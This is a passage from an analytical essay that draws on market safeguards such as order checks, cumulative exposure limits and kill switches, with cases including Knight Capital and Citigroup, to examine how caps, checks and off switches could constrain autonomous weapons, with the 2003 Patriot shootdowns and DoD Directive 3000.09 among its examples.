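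Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

An earlier accident at the same bank shows that correctly rejecting an order can also do damage. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move its holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two, and managed to send an order for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. They didn't notice the rejected sale until after the auction. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the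 next morning.

The staff had a legitimate reason to split the order, but doing so showed how easily anyone can get under a limit on single orders. The check was also applied to each half separately, even though both belonged to one plan. In a military operation, for example, a plan might call for a drone to destroy an air-defence radar before a helicopter flies past it. If a check blocks the drone's strike and nobody tells the helicopter's crew, they could be killed. A check that blocks one of several linked actions should therefore hold up the others too.

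### Why a count cannot stop the first wrong strike

Any cap that allows even one engagement can allow a wrong one. The bound in the previous section, N ≤ B + rT, can't fall below one unless B is zero, which would mean that a person has to authorize every launch. Rate limits and cumulative limits control how many mistakes a machine makes before somebody intervenes, but only a check on each action can stop the first mistake.

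Most of the market tests have a rough military equivalent. The software could reject a target outside the area the commander approved, much as an exchange rejects an order priced outside the permitted band. It could compare the size of the warhead with the distance to the nearest building. A test for duplicates would stop a second drone from attacking a truck that the first had already destroyed, when the people around it might be rescuers. A no-strike list of hospitals, schools and similar sites would work like a broker's list of restricted securities. The software would accept launch requests only from officers with current authority.

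But a trading order is much easier to check than a launch request. The order contains its size and price, and the exchange knows the current market price. A launch request might contain coordinates and the words "armoured vehicle", but the vehicle could be an ambulance. The software can check the coordinates against a map with near certainty. To check the description, it has to know what is at that spot, which the targeting software may have got wrong.

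This suggests that hard blocks should depend on facts a computer can establish reliably, such as the target's position, the time, and whether the commander's authorization has expired. Doubts about what the target is would produce a soft block, which an officer could override. If most of those warnings are false, the officer will learn to override them, as traders do. A designer could limit the number of warnings, put the most serious first, and make the officer answer each one separately. This would be slow, and some officers would still approve everything.

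A check makes the first wrong strike less likely, and a cap limits the damage when the check fails completely. Suppose the drones in the earlier example propose attacks on 40 ambulances, and a check misses one wrong target in ten. If the misses are unrelated, the drones will attack four ambulances on average. But if the check relies on the same camera images as the targeting software, its misses will be related, and it may well approve all 40 attacks. Only the cap would then stop the drones, after four attacks.

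Adding checks may help less than it seems. Two checks that each miss one wrong target in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if they fail in the same cases. A second check therefore helps most when it uses a different source of information from the first, such as a map of protected sites or another kind of sensor.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

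Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The US military's investigation into the loss of the F/A-18 found that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

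Probably no numerical cap would have helped. Each shootdown was its battery's first mistaken engagement, so a limit of one per battery would have allowed both. A limit shared by all batteries might have stopped the second, but one that tight would probably also have prevented Patriot from intercepting some Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine of them during the war. Separate limits for each type of target would not have worked either, because the software classified the two aircraft as different types.

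Even a cap of zero autonomous launches, with a person approving every launch, might not have saved the Tornado, because people did approve that launch, using information from the system that had made the mistake. The crew also lacked the usual information about the wider airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit.

Better checks on each launch might have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered models from around the world instead of only the threat from Iraq. Citigroup's $2 billion limit was too wide in the same way. The usual cross-check, in which equipment on friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query, also failed. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power, and the battery had not loaded one of the sets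 of codes.

The crew thus had no evidence that the aircraft was friendly, but that didn't show it was hostile. A cautious designer would make the software refuse to fire when the query gets no answer and the other evidence is weak. A flat rule against firing without an answer would stop the battery from firing at enemy missiles, which don't answer the query either.

The F/A-18 case also counts against the previous section's suggestion that a ship's software could fire more freely at anything flying much faster than an airliner. A ballistic missile is much faster than a fighter, but the battery still confused the two. A speed test relies on the radar track, so it can give the wrong result when the track is wrong.

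The number of friendly aircraft made these problems worse. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, and the some 60 Patriot units in the region could observe friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software had misjudged only one flight in 10,000, it would still have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. A check that looks excellent in a test with equal numbers of friends and enemies can be dangerous where nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The board concluded that Patriot's operation had been too automatic and that crews needed more involvement and control.

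### Cancelling a trade and undoing a strike

Markets can tolerate imperfect checks partly because they can reverse some mistakes. On the evening after the Flash Crash, the American exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the fall. The SEC's 2010 release on the market access rule cites the technology company Rambus, whose shares fell about 35% that January because of erroneous trades. Exchanges cancelled a series of trades made about $5 below the day's average price.

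Cancelling trades is a crude remedy. After the Flash Crash, people who had sold at half the earlier price were held to their trades, while people who had bought at a penny in good faith had theirs cancelled. But an exchange can cancel a trade because it controls the record, and if it lets a bad trade stand, money can still compensate the loser. Nobody can cancel a missile strike after it lands, and the money that governments sometimes pay to the families of civilians they have killed doesn't undo the deaths. Some cyber attacks are easier to reverse, because the victim can restore deleted files from a backup, but a backup can't undo harm to patients if the attack stopped a hospital's equipment in the meantime.

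This difference should affect how strict a check is. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is a mistake, L the harm if a mistaken action goes ahead, and G the harm if the check refuses a correct one. Refusing does less expected harm when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, or equivalently when

p > G / (G + L)

If a mistaken action is 99 times as harmful as refusing a correct one, the check should refuse any action with more than a 1% chance of being a mistake. If 90% of the harm from a mistake can later be undone, the ratio falls to 9.9 and the threshold rises to about 9%. A check on irreversible actions should therefore refuse many that an exchange would reasonably let through.

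The values of L and G have to come from moral and military judgment. Refusing to fire may also cause irreversible harm. A trader whose share order is refused usually just misses an opportunity, but a Patriot battery that holds its fire against a real missile may lose its own crew or the town behind it. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the battery should fire unless the target is more likely than not to be friendly.

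Delaying a planned attack on a parked truck usually does little harm, because the truck will often still be there in an hour. A military could therefore make its checks very strict for attacks that can wait, and accept more risk of error in defence against missiles that are about to land. Both Patriot shootdowns happened during missile defence, when a strict check can do the most harm and the crew has the least time to question what the screen shows.

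## Limits on the total that may build up

Many small, sensibly priced orders can add up to a loss that ruins a firm, even if each one passes its own checks and they come too slowly to trip a throttle. A broker or exchange therefore also needs a cumulative limit, which caps the total across many actions. Weapons need one for the same reason. A drone that attacks one target an hour would stay under almost any throttle but would attack 168 targets in a week.

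### Capital, credit and position

In markets, a cumulative limit is usually a sum of money. The SEC staff explain that in the market access rule, "credit" generally refers to the activity of a broker's customers and "capital" to the broker's own trading. A position limit instead caps how much of a security or contract a trader may build up in either direction, long or short. A trader with a long position owns the security and gains when its price rises, while a trader with a short position has sold something it doesn't own and loses when the price rises.

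Firms set position limits for a single product, a trader, a group of traders or the whole firm. FIA calls such a limit a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading and distinguishes it from a credit limit. A firm that trades through several channels can't easily work out in time exactly what it held at the start of the day, so the limit covers what it builds up during the day. A military could likewise count engagements since a commander's last authorization, without a complete record of what its forces had done before.

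### How the running total works

Exposure is what a trader could lose on positions already held plus orders that may still trade. CME Group's *Globex Credit Controls* estimates it by counting each futures contract at its maintenance margin, the deposit a trader must keep in order to hold the contract. For purchases, the running total is:

Long usage = open buy orders + filled buys − filled sells

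The exchange accepts a new purchase only if its margin is no more than the limit minus this total. CME Group gives the example of an order for 500 futures on five-year US Treasury notes. At a margin of $1,300 each, the order needs at least $650,000 of the limit to be unused.

Suppose a firm has an exposure limit of $2 million, and a separate check blocks any order for more than 500 contracts. The firm places a series of orders, each for exactly 500. The exposure limit and the series of orders are invented.

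| Step | Open buy orders | Filled buys | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A arrives and the exchange accepts it | $650,000 | $0 | $650,000 |
| Order B arrives and the exchange accepts it | $1,300,000 | $0 | $1,300,000 |
| Order A trades | $650,000 | $650,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Order C arrives and the exchange accepts it | $1,300,000 | $650,000 | $1,950,000 |
| Order D arrives and the exchange rejects it | $1,300,000 | $650,000 | $1,950,000 |
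| The firm cancels order C | $650,000 | $650,000 | $1,300,000 |
| The firm sends order D again and the exchange accepts it | $1,300,000 | $650,000 | $1,950,000 |

All four orders pass the size check, but accepting D the first time would have taken the total to $2.6 million. The total doesn't change when order A trades, because the exchange already reserved room for it when it arrived. An exchange that counted only completed trades would have had a total of $650,000 when D arrived, and would have accepted it. The firm would then have gone over its limit as soon as the waiting orders traded. Trading Technologies' *Portfolio Calculations and Trade Out* describes a commercial trading system that reserves room in a similar way. The software calculates the worst-case margin for an account's positions and waiting orders, and sets that amount aside from the account's credit.

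When a firm reaches its limit, CME Group rejects new orders on that side of the market but still accepts cancellations, so the firm can always reduce its exposure.

A weapon system could reserve part of its allowance when the software approves a launch and release that part when the weapon confirms that it has aborted. If a drone has permission to attack and then loses contact, the reservation should stay, because the drone may still attack. A missile that misses should also stay in the count, because it still lands somewhere and may cause damage.

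CME Group subtracts sales from purchases, because selling a contract cancels the risk of having bought it. The New York Stock Exchange's gross credit limit counts both as positive amounts, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2024). A firm that buys $1 million of shares and sells $1 million of others has therefore used $2 million of its limit. A military total also has to add up every strike, because a second strike never cancels the first.

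At the request of trading firms, the same notice added two versions of the limit, one covering only open orders and the other only executed orders. Both would be useful for weapons, because a cap on open actions would limit how many missiles could be in the air at once, and a cap on completed actions would limit how many strikes the system could make in all. Cboe's *Maximum Open Order Limits* describes a cap on open orders. Cboe's futures exchange allows 100,000 of them on one connection and rejects new ones until the number drops. A firm could send millions of orders in a day without breaching that limit if enough of them closed along the way.

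*CME Globex Credit Controls (GC2)*, CME Group's help page for the same credit system, describes two more settings. The exchange resets each firm's filled positions to zero every afternoon, so the firm's total covers a fixed one-day window. A weapon's total shouldn't reset by itself, because a faulty machine could then use up a new allowance every day. A newly created firm also starts with an exposure limit of zero and can't trade until somebody responsible for its risk enters a higher figure. A new drone should start the same way.

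### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, a router that received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent them to exchanges as one or more child orders. SMARS had a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares Power Peg had traded and stopped it when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if anything switched Power Peg on again,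 it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Staff began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

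The first warnings were automatic emails, which an internal system began sending to a group of Knight staff at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. The emails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Seven servers then processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that record never reached SMARS.

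The unwanted trades accumulated in a holding account, the 33 Account. It had a $2 million limit on its gross position, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count orders still waiting to trade.

Knight relied on people watching PMON, a program that showed positions after the trades had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It was also delayed when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position growing in the 33 Account at the open, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources.

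Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident or for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. This left Knight with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

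The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a check on order size would not have caught the problem. Knight did have a price check on parent orders, but it didn't cover orders received before the market opened that were meant for the opening auction, which included these 212. The long and short positions together reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the 33 Account. If they grew at a steady pace, a working limit of $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second. A limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary business, but one of $200 million would still have stopped the router in under a minute and a half.

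This holds only for a gross limit. Knight's long and short positions differed by $350 million, so at the same steady pace, a $200 million net limit would have taken about 26 minutes to stop the orders.

A cumulative limit also works when nobody understands the fault. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million because it generated prices from test data left over from a weekend exercise. Knight changed the system involved but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. A firm-wide limit connected to the systems that send orders would have covered both this accident and the one in August 2012, although their technical causes were unrelated.

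Knight's original counter was a cumulative limit, and a change to the surrounding software disabled it. Running a weapon's counter on separate hardware would guard against this. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A launcher could have a simple version of that control. If a commander authorized four engagements, a separate device would release four weapons and then lock, even if the targeting software's own count had failed. Technicians could look for the fault while the launcher was locked, so a failed repair would do much less harm.

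### One limit for many machines

Knight's router ran on eight servers, so a separate $2 million limit on each would have allowed $16 million in total. Brokers that trade on several exchanges have the same problem. SEC staff say a broker using several stand-alone control systems must coordinate them. FINRA has criticised firms that relied too heavily on such systems without looking at the total, for example by not assessing a customer's excessive messages across different connections and trading venues.

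Computer scientists have studied this problem in detail. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes a company with 10 data centres that wants to limit a service's traffic to 100 megabits a second. If each centre may use the whole limit, together they can send 1,000. Giving each centre a tenth of the limit keeps the total from exceeding 100, but a busy centre then has to turn traffic away while a quiet one leaves its share unused.

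The centres can do better by sharing their traffic levels, but messages take time. Raghavan and colleagues point out that such a system can't be both perfectly accurate and instantly responsive to changes in demand. In one of their designs, each centre estimates the total demand and discards a random fraction of its own traffic, equal to (demand − limit) / demand. If demand is 150 megabits a second and the limit is 100, every centre discards about a third. In another design, each centre adjusts its own limit to its share of the demand. In tests, this second design held total traffic close to 50 megabits a second with as many as 490 limiters.

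Both designs suit internet traffic, because a brief excess does little damage and the sender can send lost data again. They would limit missiles poorly, because the average rate of fire could be acceptable while the total number fired was too high. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about newer services, describing it as a fundamental challenge to build a limiter that is accurate, always available and able to serve many users.

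Delay matters even more when machines act fast. In an invented case, an army has 10 launchers that can each fire once a second, and it wants no more than 100 shots in all. The launchers report every shot to a central counter, which orders them to stop when the count reaches 100. The report and the order together take 5 seconds. The launchers reach 100 shots after 10 seconds, but the order takes effect at 15 seconds, by which time they have fired 150. With m launchers, a rate of fire f for each, and a delay d, the excess can be as large as:

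Excess = m × f × d

In this example, the excess is 10 × 1 × 5, or 50 shots. Lowering the cap doesn't reduce the excess, so with a cap of 20 the launchers could fire 70 shots.

The counter could instead send the stop order once it has counted 50 shots, which leaves room for the 50 that the launchers may fire before the order takes effect. The total then stays within 100 if the delay is never longer than 5 seconds. But when the launchers are firing slowly, they fire few shots during the delay, and the army loses nearly half its allowance.

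In another design, each launcher must get approval from the counter before it fires. This is closest to how exchanges reserve room for an order when it arrives. The counter never approves the 101st shot, but a launcher may have to wait 5 seconds for approval, which could be too long if a missile is coming towards it.

The army could also divide the cap in advance and give each launcher 10 shots. The total can't exceed 100, and no launcher has to wait. But if the enemy attacks near only two of the launchers, those two can fire only 20 shots, while the other 80 stay with launchers that have no targets.

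### Shares that machines can pass on

A method from database design can leave less of the cap unused without exceeding it. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes how copies of a database in different parts of the world can share a limit without communicating before every update. In its example, a number starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so three copies can each receive 10 of the 30 units available to subtract. A copy may subtract up to its own share immediately. To subtract more, it must first obtain part of another copy's share.

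This works even when the copies have outdated information about each other. Only the holder of a share can use it or give it away, so the holder's record of what it has used is always complete. A transfer from another copy may not have reached the holder yet, but then the holder has more than its record shows, so the error can't cause it to exceed its share.

A launcher that transferred five shots from its own allowance to its neighbour's would subtract them before sending the message. If the message arrived late, neither launcher could use those five shots in the meantime, but they could never both use them.

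Other computing papers use the same idea. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies it to a health system's budget, where a copy consults the others only when its own share is too small. According to *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), when a share runs out, the next request either fails or waits for contact with a copy that has some left. *Structural Analysis and Optimal Design of Distributed System Throttlers* (2017) describes servers that keep adjusting their own limits using their neighbours' data, while the sum of the limits stays fixed.

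The guarantee depends on assumptions that might not hold on a battlefield. Balegas and colleagues assume that a machine may crash but that its memory is intact if it recovers. A launcher that restarted with a fresh allowance of 10 shots would break the cap, so its counter has to survive a loss of power. They also assume that every machine follows the rules. A launcher with a faulty counter could fire more than its share, and the other nine could not prevent it.

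### What jamming does to each design

Jamming, which drowns out radio signals with interference, turns a 5-second delay into one of unknown length. The table compares the designs for the 10 launchers and the cap of 100.

| Design | Most shots with a 5-second delay | Most shots if jamming cuts every link from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher has the whole cap | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A central counter orders a stop at 100 | 150 | As many as the magazines hold |
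| Each launcher asks before every shot | 100 | 0 |
| Each launcher has a fixed share of 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Each launcher has a share it can pass on | 100 | 100 |

During jamming, the design that relies on an order to stop is the most dangerous, because the order never arrives. Requiring permission before every shot is the safest for bystanders but could leave the launchers defenceless. Fixed shares work as before. Shares that launchers can pass on become fixed when the jamming begins, so a launcher under attack can no longer draw on its neighbours' shares.

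Keeping a spare copy of the central counter doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cap is 100 shots, and the launchers have fired 40 when jamming splits them into two groups, each with its own copy. Both copies show 60 shots left, so if each group uses them all, the total reaches 160. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for AI agents that spend from a common budget. When one group spends a unit, it leaves one fewer for a group it can't reach, so the paper's remedy is to give out exclusive shares in advance.

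Drones that never come back create a further problem. If one disappears with 10 unused shots, its commander can't tell whether it has crashed or is still flying out of contact, so giving those shots to another drone could break the cap. An expiry time would help. If the allowance ends after an hour on the drone's own clock, the commander can reissue the shots after an hour and a few minutes, which allows for a slow clock.

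A sensible arrangement might give each of the 10 launchers 6 shots and leave 40 with an officer, who could send them to whichever launcher needed more. If jamming cut off contact with the officer from the start, the launchers could fire at most 60 shots. Losing contact would therefore lower the total instead of raising it, but a launcher under heavy attack would run out after 6 shots.

### What a military total could count

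A trading firm can add futures, options and shares together because they all have a value in money. CME Group also adjusts for risk. In its example, 500 Treasury futures use $650,000 of the limit, but 500 options to buy the same futures use only $157,300, because CME expects each option's price to move about a quarter as much as the future's. Military planners have no comparable formula for counting trucks and bridges in a common unit.

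Markets also use cruder counts. NYSE offers limits on its options markets based on the number of transactions, the volume traded or a percentage, but firms there can also set a limit in dollars. A military would have to rely on counts alone, and each kind of count has serious faults.

The simplest unit for a cap is the engagement, since that is what a commander usually authorizes. But one engagement can mean one shot at one truck or an attack on a column of 40. If the software is allowed to treat the column as a single target, a cap of four engagements could allow attacks on 160 trucks.

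Munitions are the easiest thing to count reliably, because a launcher can detect what has physically left it and a software fault can't easily corrupt that count. But a small warhead and a 900-kilogram bomb each count as one, so a cap on munitions gives planners a reason to choose bigger ones. Adding up the weight of explosive would remove that incentive, but a small warhead in a crowded market can kill more people than a large one in an empty field. Cyber attacks release nothing physical to count.

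Separate totals for each type of target match a commander's concerns more closely. A force might have permission to attack 20 vehicles and 2 buildings but no bridges. But software that mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles will count them against the vehicle limit.

The closest equivalent to money would be an estimate of how many civilians each strike is likely to kill. Some militaries already make these estimates for planned attacks. A running total could show harm that checks on single strikes miss. If the limit for one strike is 2 expected deaths, 50 strikes could each pass and together reach 100 expected deaths. But the estimate may depend on the same mistaken information as the strike. If analysts mistake a bus full of families for a troop carrier, they may enter the expected civilian deaths as zero.

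Approving a number of deaths in advance is also morally dangerous, because people may come to treat it as an allowance they are entitled to use. The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage in each attack. Being under the limit doesn't excuse an attack that fails this test.

None of these units can be added up as reliably as money. Two losses of $1 million cost a firm about as much as one loss of $2 million, but destroying the second of two bridges into a town may do far more harm than destroying the first. A firm can also recalculate its losses every second from market prices, while an army may need days to find out what a strike did and sometimes never does.

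The comparison makes market limits look slightly better than they are, though, because exposure mainly measures what the trader and its broker could lose and is much worse at measuring harm to anyone else. During Knight's 45 minutes, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in them. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and Knight's $460 million loss doesn't include what that cost them. A cap on weapons mainly has to protect people outside the force using them, and even a limit set in money protects outsiders badly.

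Without a common unit, the best option is probably to set several crude limits at once and stop when any one is reached. CME Group does something similar when a firm sets both an exposure limit and a maximum quantity, and applies whichever is stricter. A commander might allow 20 munitions in all, with no more than 12 for vehicles, 2 for buildings and 6 for any one town. If software mistook ambulances in a single town for armoured vehicles, the town limit would stop the attacks after 6 munitions, while the vehicle limit alone would have allowed 12. The town limit would also hold however badly the software misidentified its targets.

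## Switching an algorithm off

Most limits reject an order but let the program try again. A kill switch blocks all new orders from a trader or algorithm and usually cancels those still waiting. Firms need one when they know a program has to stop but don't yet understand the fault. An army whose drones began attacking the wrong vehicles would be in the same position, but a drone in the air is harder to stop than an order on a computer.

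### From the trigger to the restart

A person, a breached limit or a lost connection can trigger the switch, and Cboe offers all three on its American exchanges. A customer's staff can use Cboe's website to block new orders, cancel all open orders, or do both at once, and they can also let their own software operate these controls. The exchange's duplicate test can block new orders automatically. If a firm has turned on "cancel on disconnect", the exchange cancels its open orders after receiving nothing from it for two heartbeat intervals. A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that the connection still works.

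Each trigger misses some faults. A person can switch an algorithm off only after noticing the problem, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) calls for real-time alerts when trading looks disorderly or breaches a firm's pre-trade limits. Alerts don't help if nobody acts on them, as happened at Citigroup. A limit trips only if the fault increases the quantity being limited. Cancel on disconnect works when a cable is cut, but it would have missed Knight Capital's fault because the router stayed connected and kept trading.

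The block on new orders should come before the cancellations or at the same time. Otherwise a program that is still running may replace its orders as fast as the exchange cancels them. While Cboe's block is on, customers can still send cancellations.

When a firm sends messages too fast, Cboe normally rejects its new orders but still processes its cancellations. A firm can instead choose a setting under which the exchange pauses and holds the excess messages, including cancellations, until the pause ends. With that setting, a program that flooded the exchange could delay the firm's own attempt to withdraw its orders.

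The conditions for restarting depend on what caused the shutdown. A customer who ticked the box to block new orders can untick it. If the duplicate test disabled a connection, the firm has to ask the exchange's Trade Desk for a reset. Having to ask is better, because somebody outside the firm hears about the problem before trading resumes. But Cboe's specification doesn't require the firm to explain the fault before the reset. A careful firm would find the cause, check that its record of what it holds matches the exchange's, and restart the program with much smaller limits.

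### Who may press the switch

European Union law provides for a switch at several levels. Two of the detailed regulations under MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading, cover trading firms and trading venues (exchanges and similar markets). *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the regulation for firms, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. In 2017, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, was asked whether this meant a single button for every kind of asset. It replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once, at any or all venues. A firm with a separate system for each kind of asset would have to make all of them respond together.

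The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Otherwise, a firm with one faulty algorithm among fifty would have to stop them all or guess which one to stop.

The European Commission also requires brokers that let customers use their market access to be able to block or cancel certain customers' orders automatically. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* contains the rules for trading venues.

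| Level | Who can act | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | The firm | Any or all of its unexecuted orders, at every venue it uses |
| Broker | The broker, automatically | Certain orders that customers send under its trading code |
| Venue | The venue, if a firm that can't delete its own orders asks, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates | The unexecuted orders of a member or a sponsored customer |
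| Regulator | The regulator, by starting a suspension | The same orders, which the venue then cancels |

The higher levels exist because the firm at fault may be unable or unwilling to stop. At Cboe, a customer trading under a broker's sponsorship owns the connection, but only the broker can change its risk settings. A firm with two trading identifiers has to change the settings for each one separately, even if both use the same connection, so a firm acting in a hurry could block one and leave the other trading.

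The operator, the commander and higher headquarters are the natural holders of a military weapon's off switch. The US government has ruled out the manufacturer. In June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system. The government has good reason for this, since an enemy might steal a company's switch, or the company might use it as leverage. But a manufacturer that found its software mistaking ambulances for trucks could only warn the Pentagon and wait for an officer to switch the system off.

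That makes monitoring by officers important. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is tiny, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

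The question will matter more if people monitor AI systems instead of approving each action, because the stop button will then be their main control. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

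### Why "off" may not be safe

The European rule for firms covers unexecuted orders and does not mention positions. A firm that has pressed the switch still holds the long and short positions its program took.

In an invented case, a program buys $2 million of shares and is about to sell $2 million of stock index futures as a hedge, so that a general fall in prices would cost the firm little. The switch trips between the two trades, and the firm is left with the shares and no hedge. If such shares typically move by 2% in a day, and if t is the number of trading days that pass, a rough estimate of the firm's gain or loss is:

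Typical gain or loss = position × daily movement × √t

An hour is 2/13 of a 6.5-hour trading day, so the typical change after an hour is about $15,700, compared with $40,000 after a full day. The firm might gain, but it never decided to take this risk, and in a crash the loss could be many times larger.

Cancelling orders can also make the position more dangerous. A "cancel all" command removes every waiting order, including any that the firm placed to limit its losses by selling if the price fell below a certain level.

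A firm has to send new orders to close a position, and a kill switch blocks them. Knight Capital still had $6.65 billion of long and short positions after its router stopped. A less restrictive switch would let through only orders that reduce exposure, but it would need an accurate record of the firm's position. If that record is wrong, an order that seems to reduce exposure may increase it.

Engineers call a condition a "safe state" if a machine can remain in it without causing danger. A lift's safe state is standing still with its brakes on. An airliner has no safe state until it lands, so its pilots can't deal with a fault by turning everything off. A trading firm is safe when it holds nothing or when its positions offset each other, and it has to keep trading to reach that state.

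### Four kinds of military stop

Stopping further launches is the easiest kind of shutdown and corresponds to blocking new orders. The launcher stays in place with its missiles on board. This is safe for bystanders, and for the crew if nobody is attacking them.

A recall is more like cancelling a waiting order, except that the drone has to fly home. In still air, a drone that can fly for 40 minutes can't get back once it has flown directly away from its base for more than 20. The recall then has to send it somewhere else, and if it lands in a field with its warhead intact, a child might find it. A returning drone also has to get past its own side's air defences. Allied air defences shot down a returning British Tornado in 2003. Planners would need to choose landing places and safe routes before the drone took off.

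Cancelling an order removes it from the exchange's computer, but an aborted missile, or its debris, still comes down somewhere. A missile can't land or turn back, so aborting it means steering it elsewhere or destroying it in the air. If it is flying at 250 metres a second and is 10 seconds from its target, it has 2.5 kilometres left to travel, and its fuel and steering limit where else it can go. Over a town, there may be no empty ground within reach.

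Shutting down a defensive system during an attack can be worse than leaving a faulty one running. Suppose a ship's defences are shooting down two missiles a minute when the crew sees the software mark a friendly helicopter as a target. If the crew turned the system off for three minutes to investigate, six missiles might get through. The crew needs a narrower stop, such as a ban on firing toward the helicopter, while the system keeps firing at the missiles. The European rule is a useful model because it requires a firm to be able to cancel some of its orders as well as all of them.

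The crew could also switch to approving each launch by hand. That preserves some defence, but it may be too slow for two missiles a minute. It also doesn't rule out mistakes, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had approved the launch.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operators intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

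This comes close to an action cap, but the directive lists time and area as constraints, not a number of engagements. If a commander set a limit of four engagements, it would probably count as one of the directive's other "operational constraints", so the weapon would have to stop or request input before a fifth. The directive doesn't require commanders to set such a limit.

Other provisions require operators to have clear procedures for turning a system's functions on and off, and the system to give them clear feedback on its status. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Testers must also confirm that a fielded weapon's critical safety features still work after changes to its software, which is something like a restart rule. Such a test might have caught Knight's faulty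 repair.

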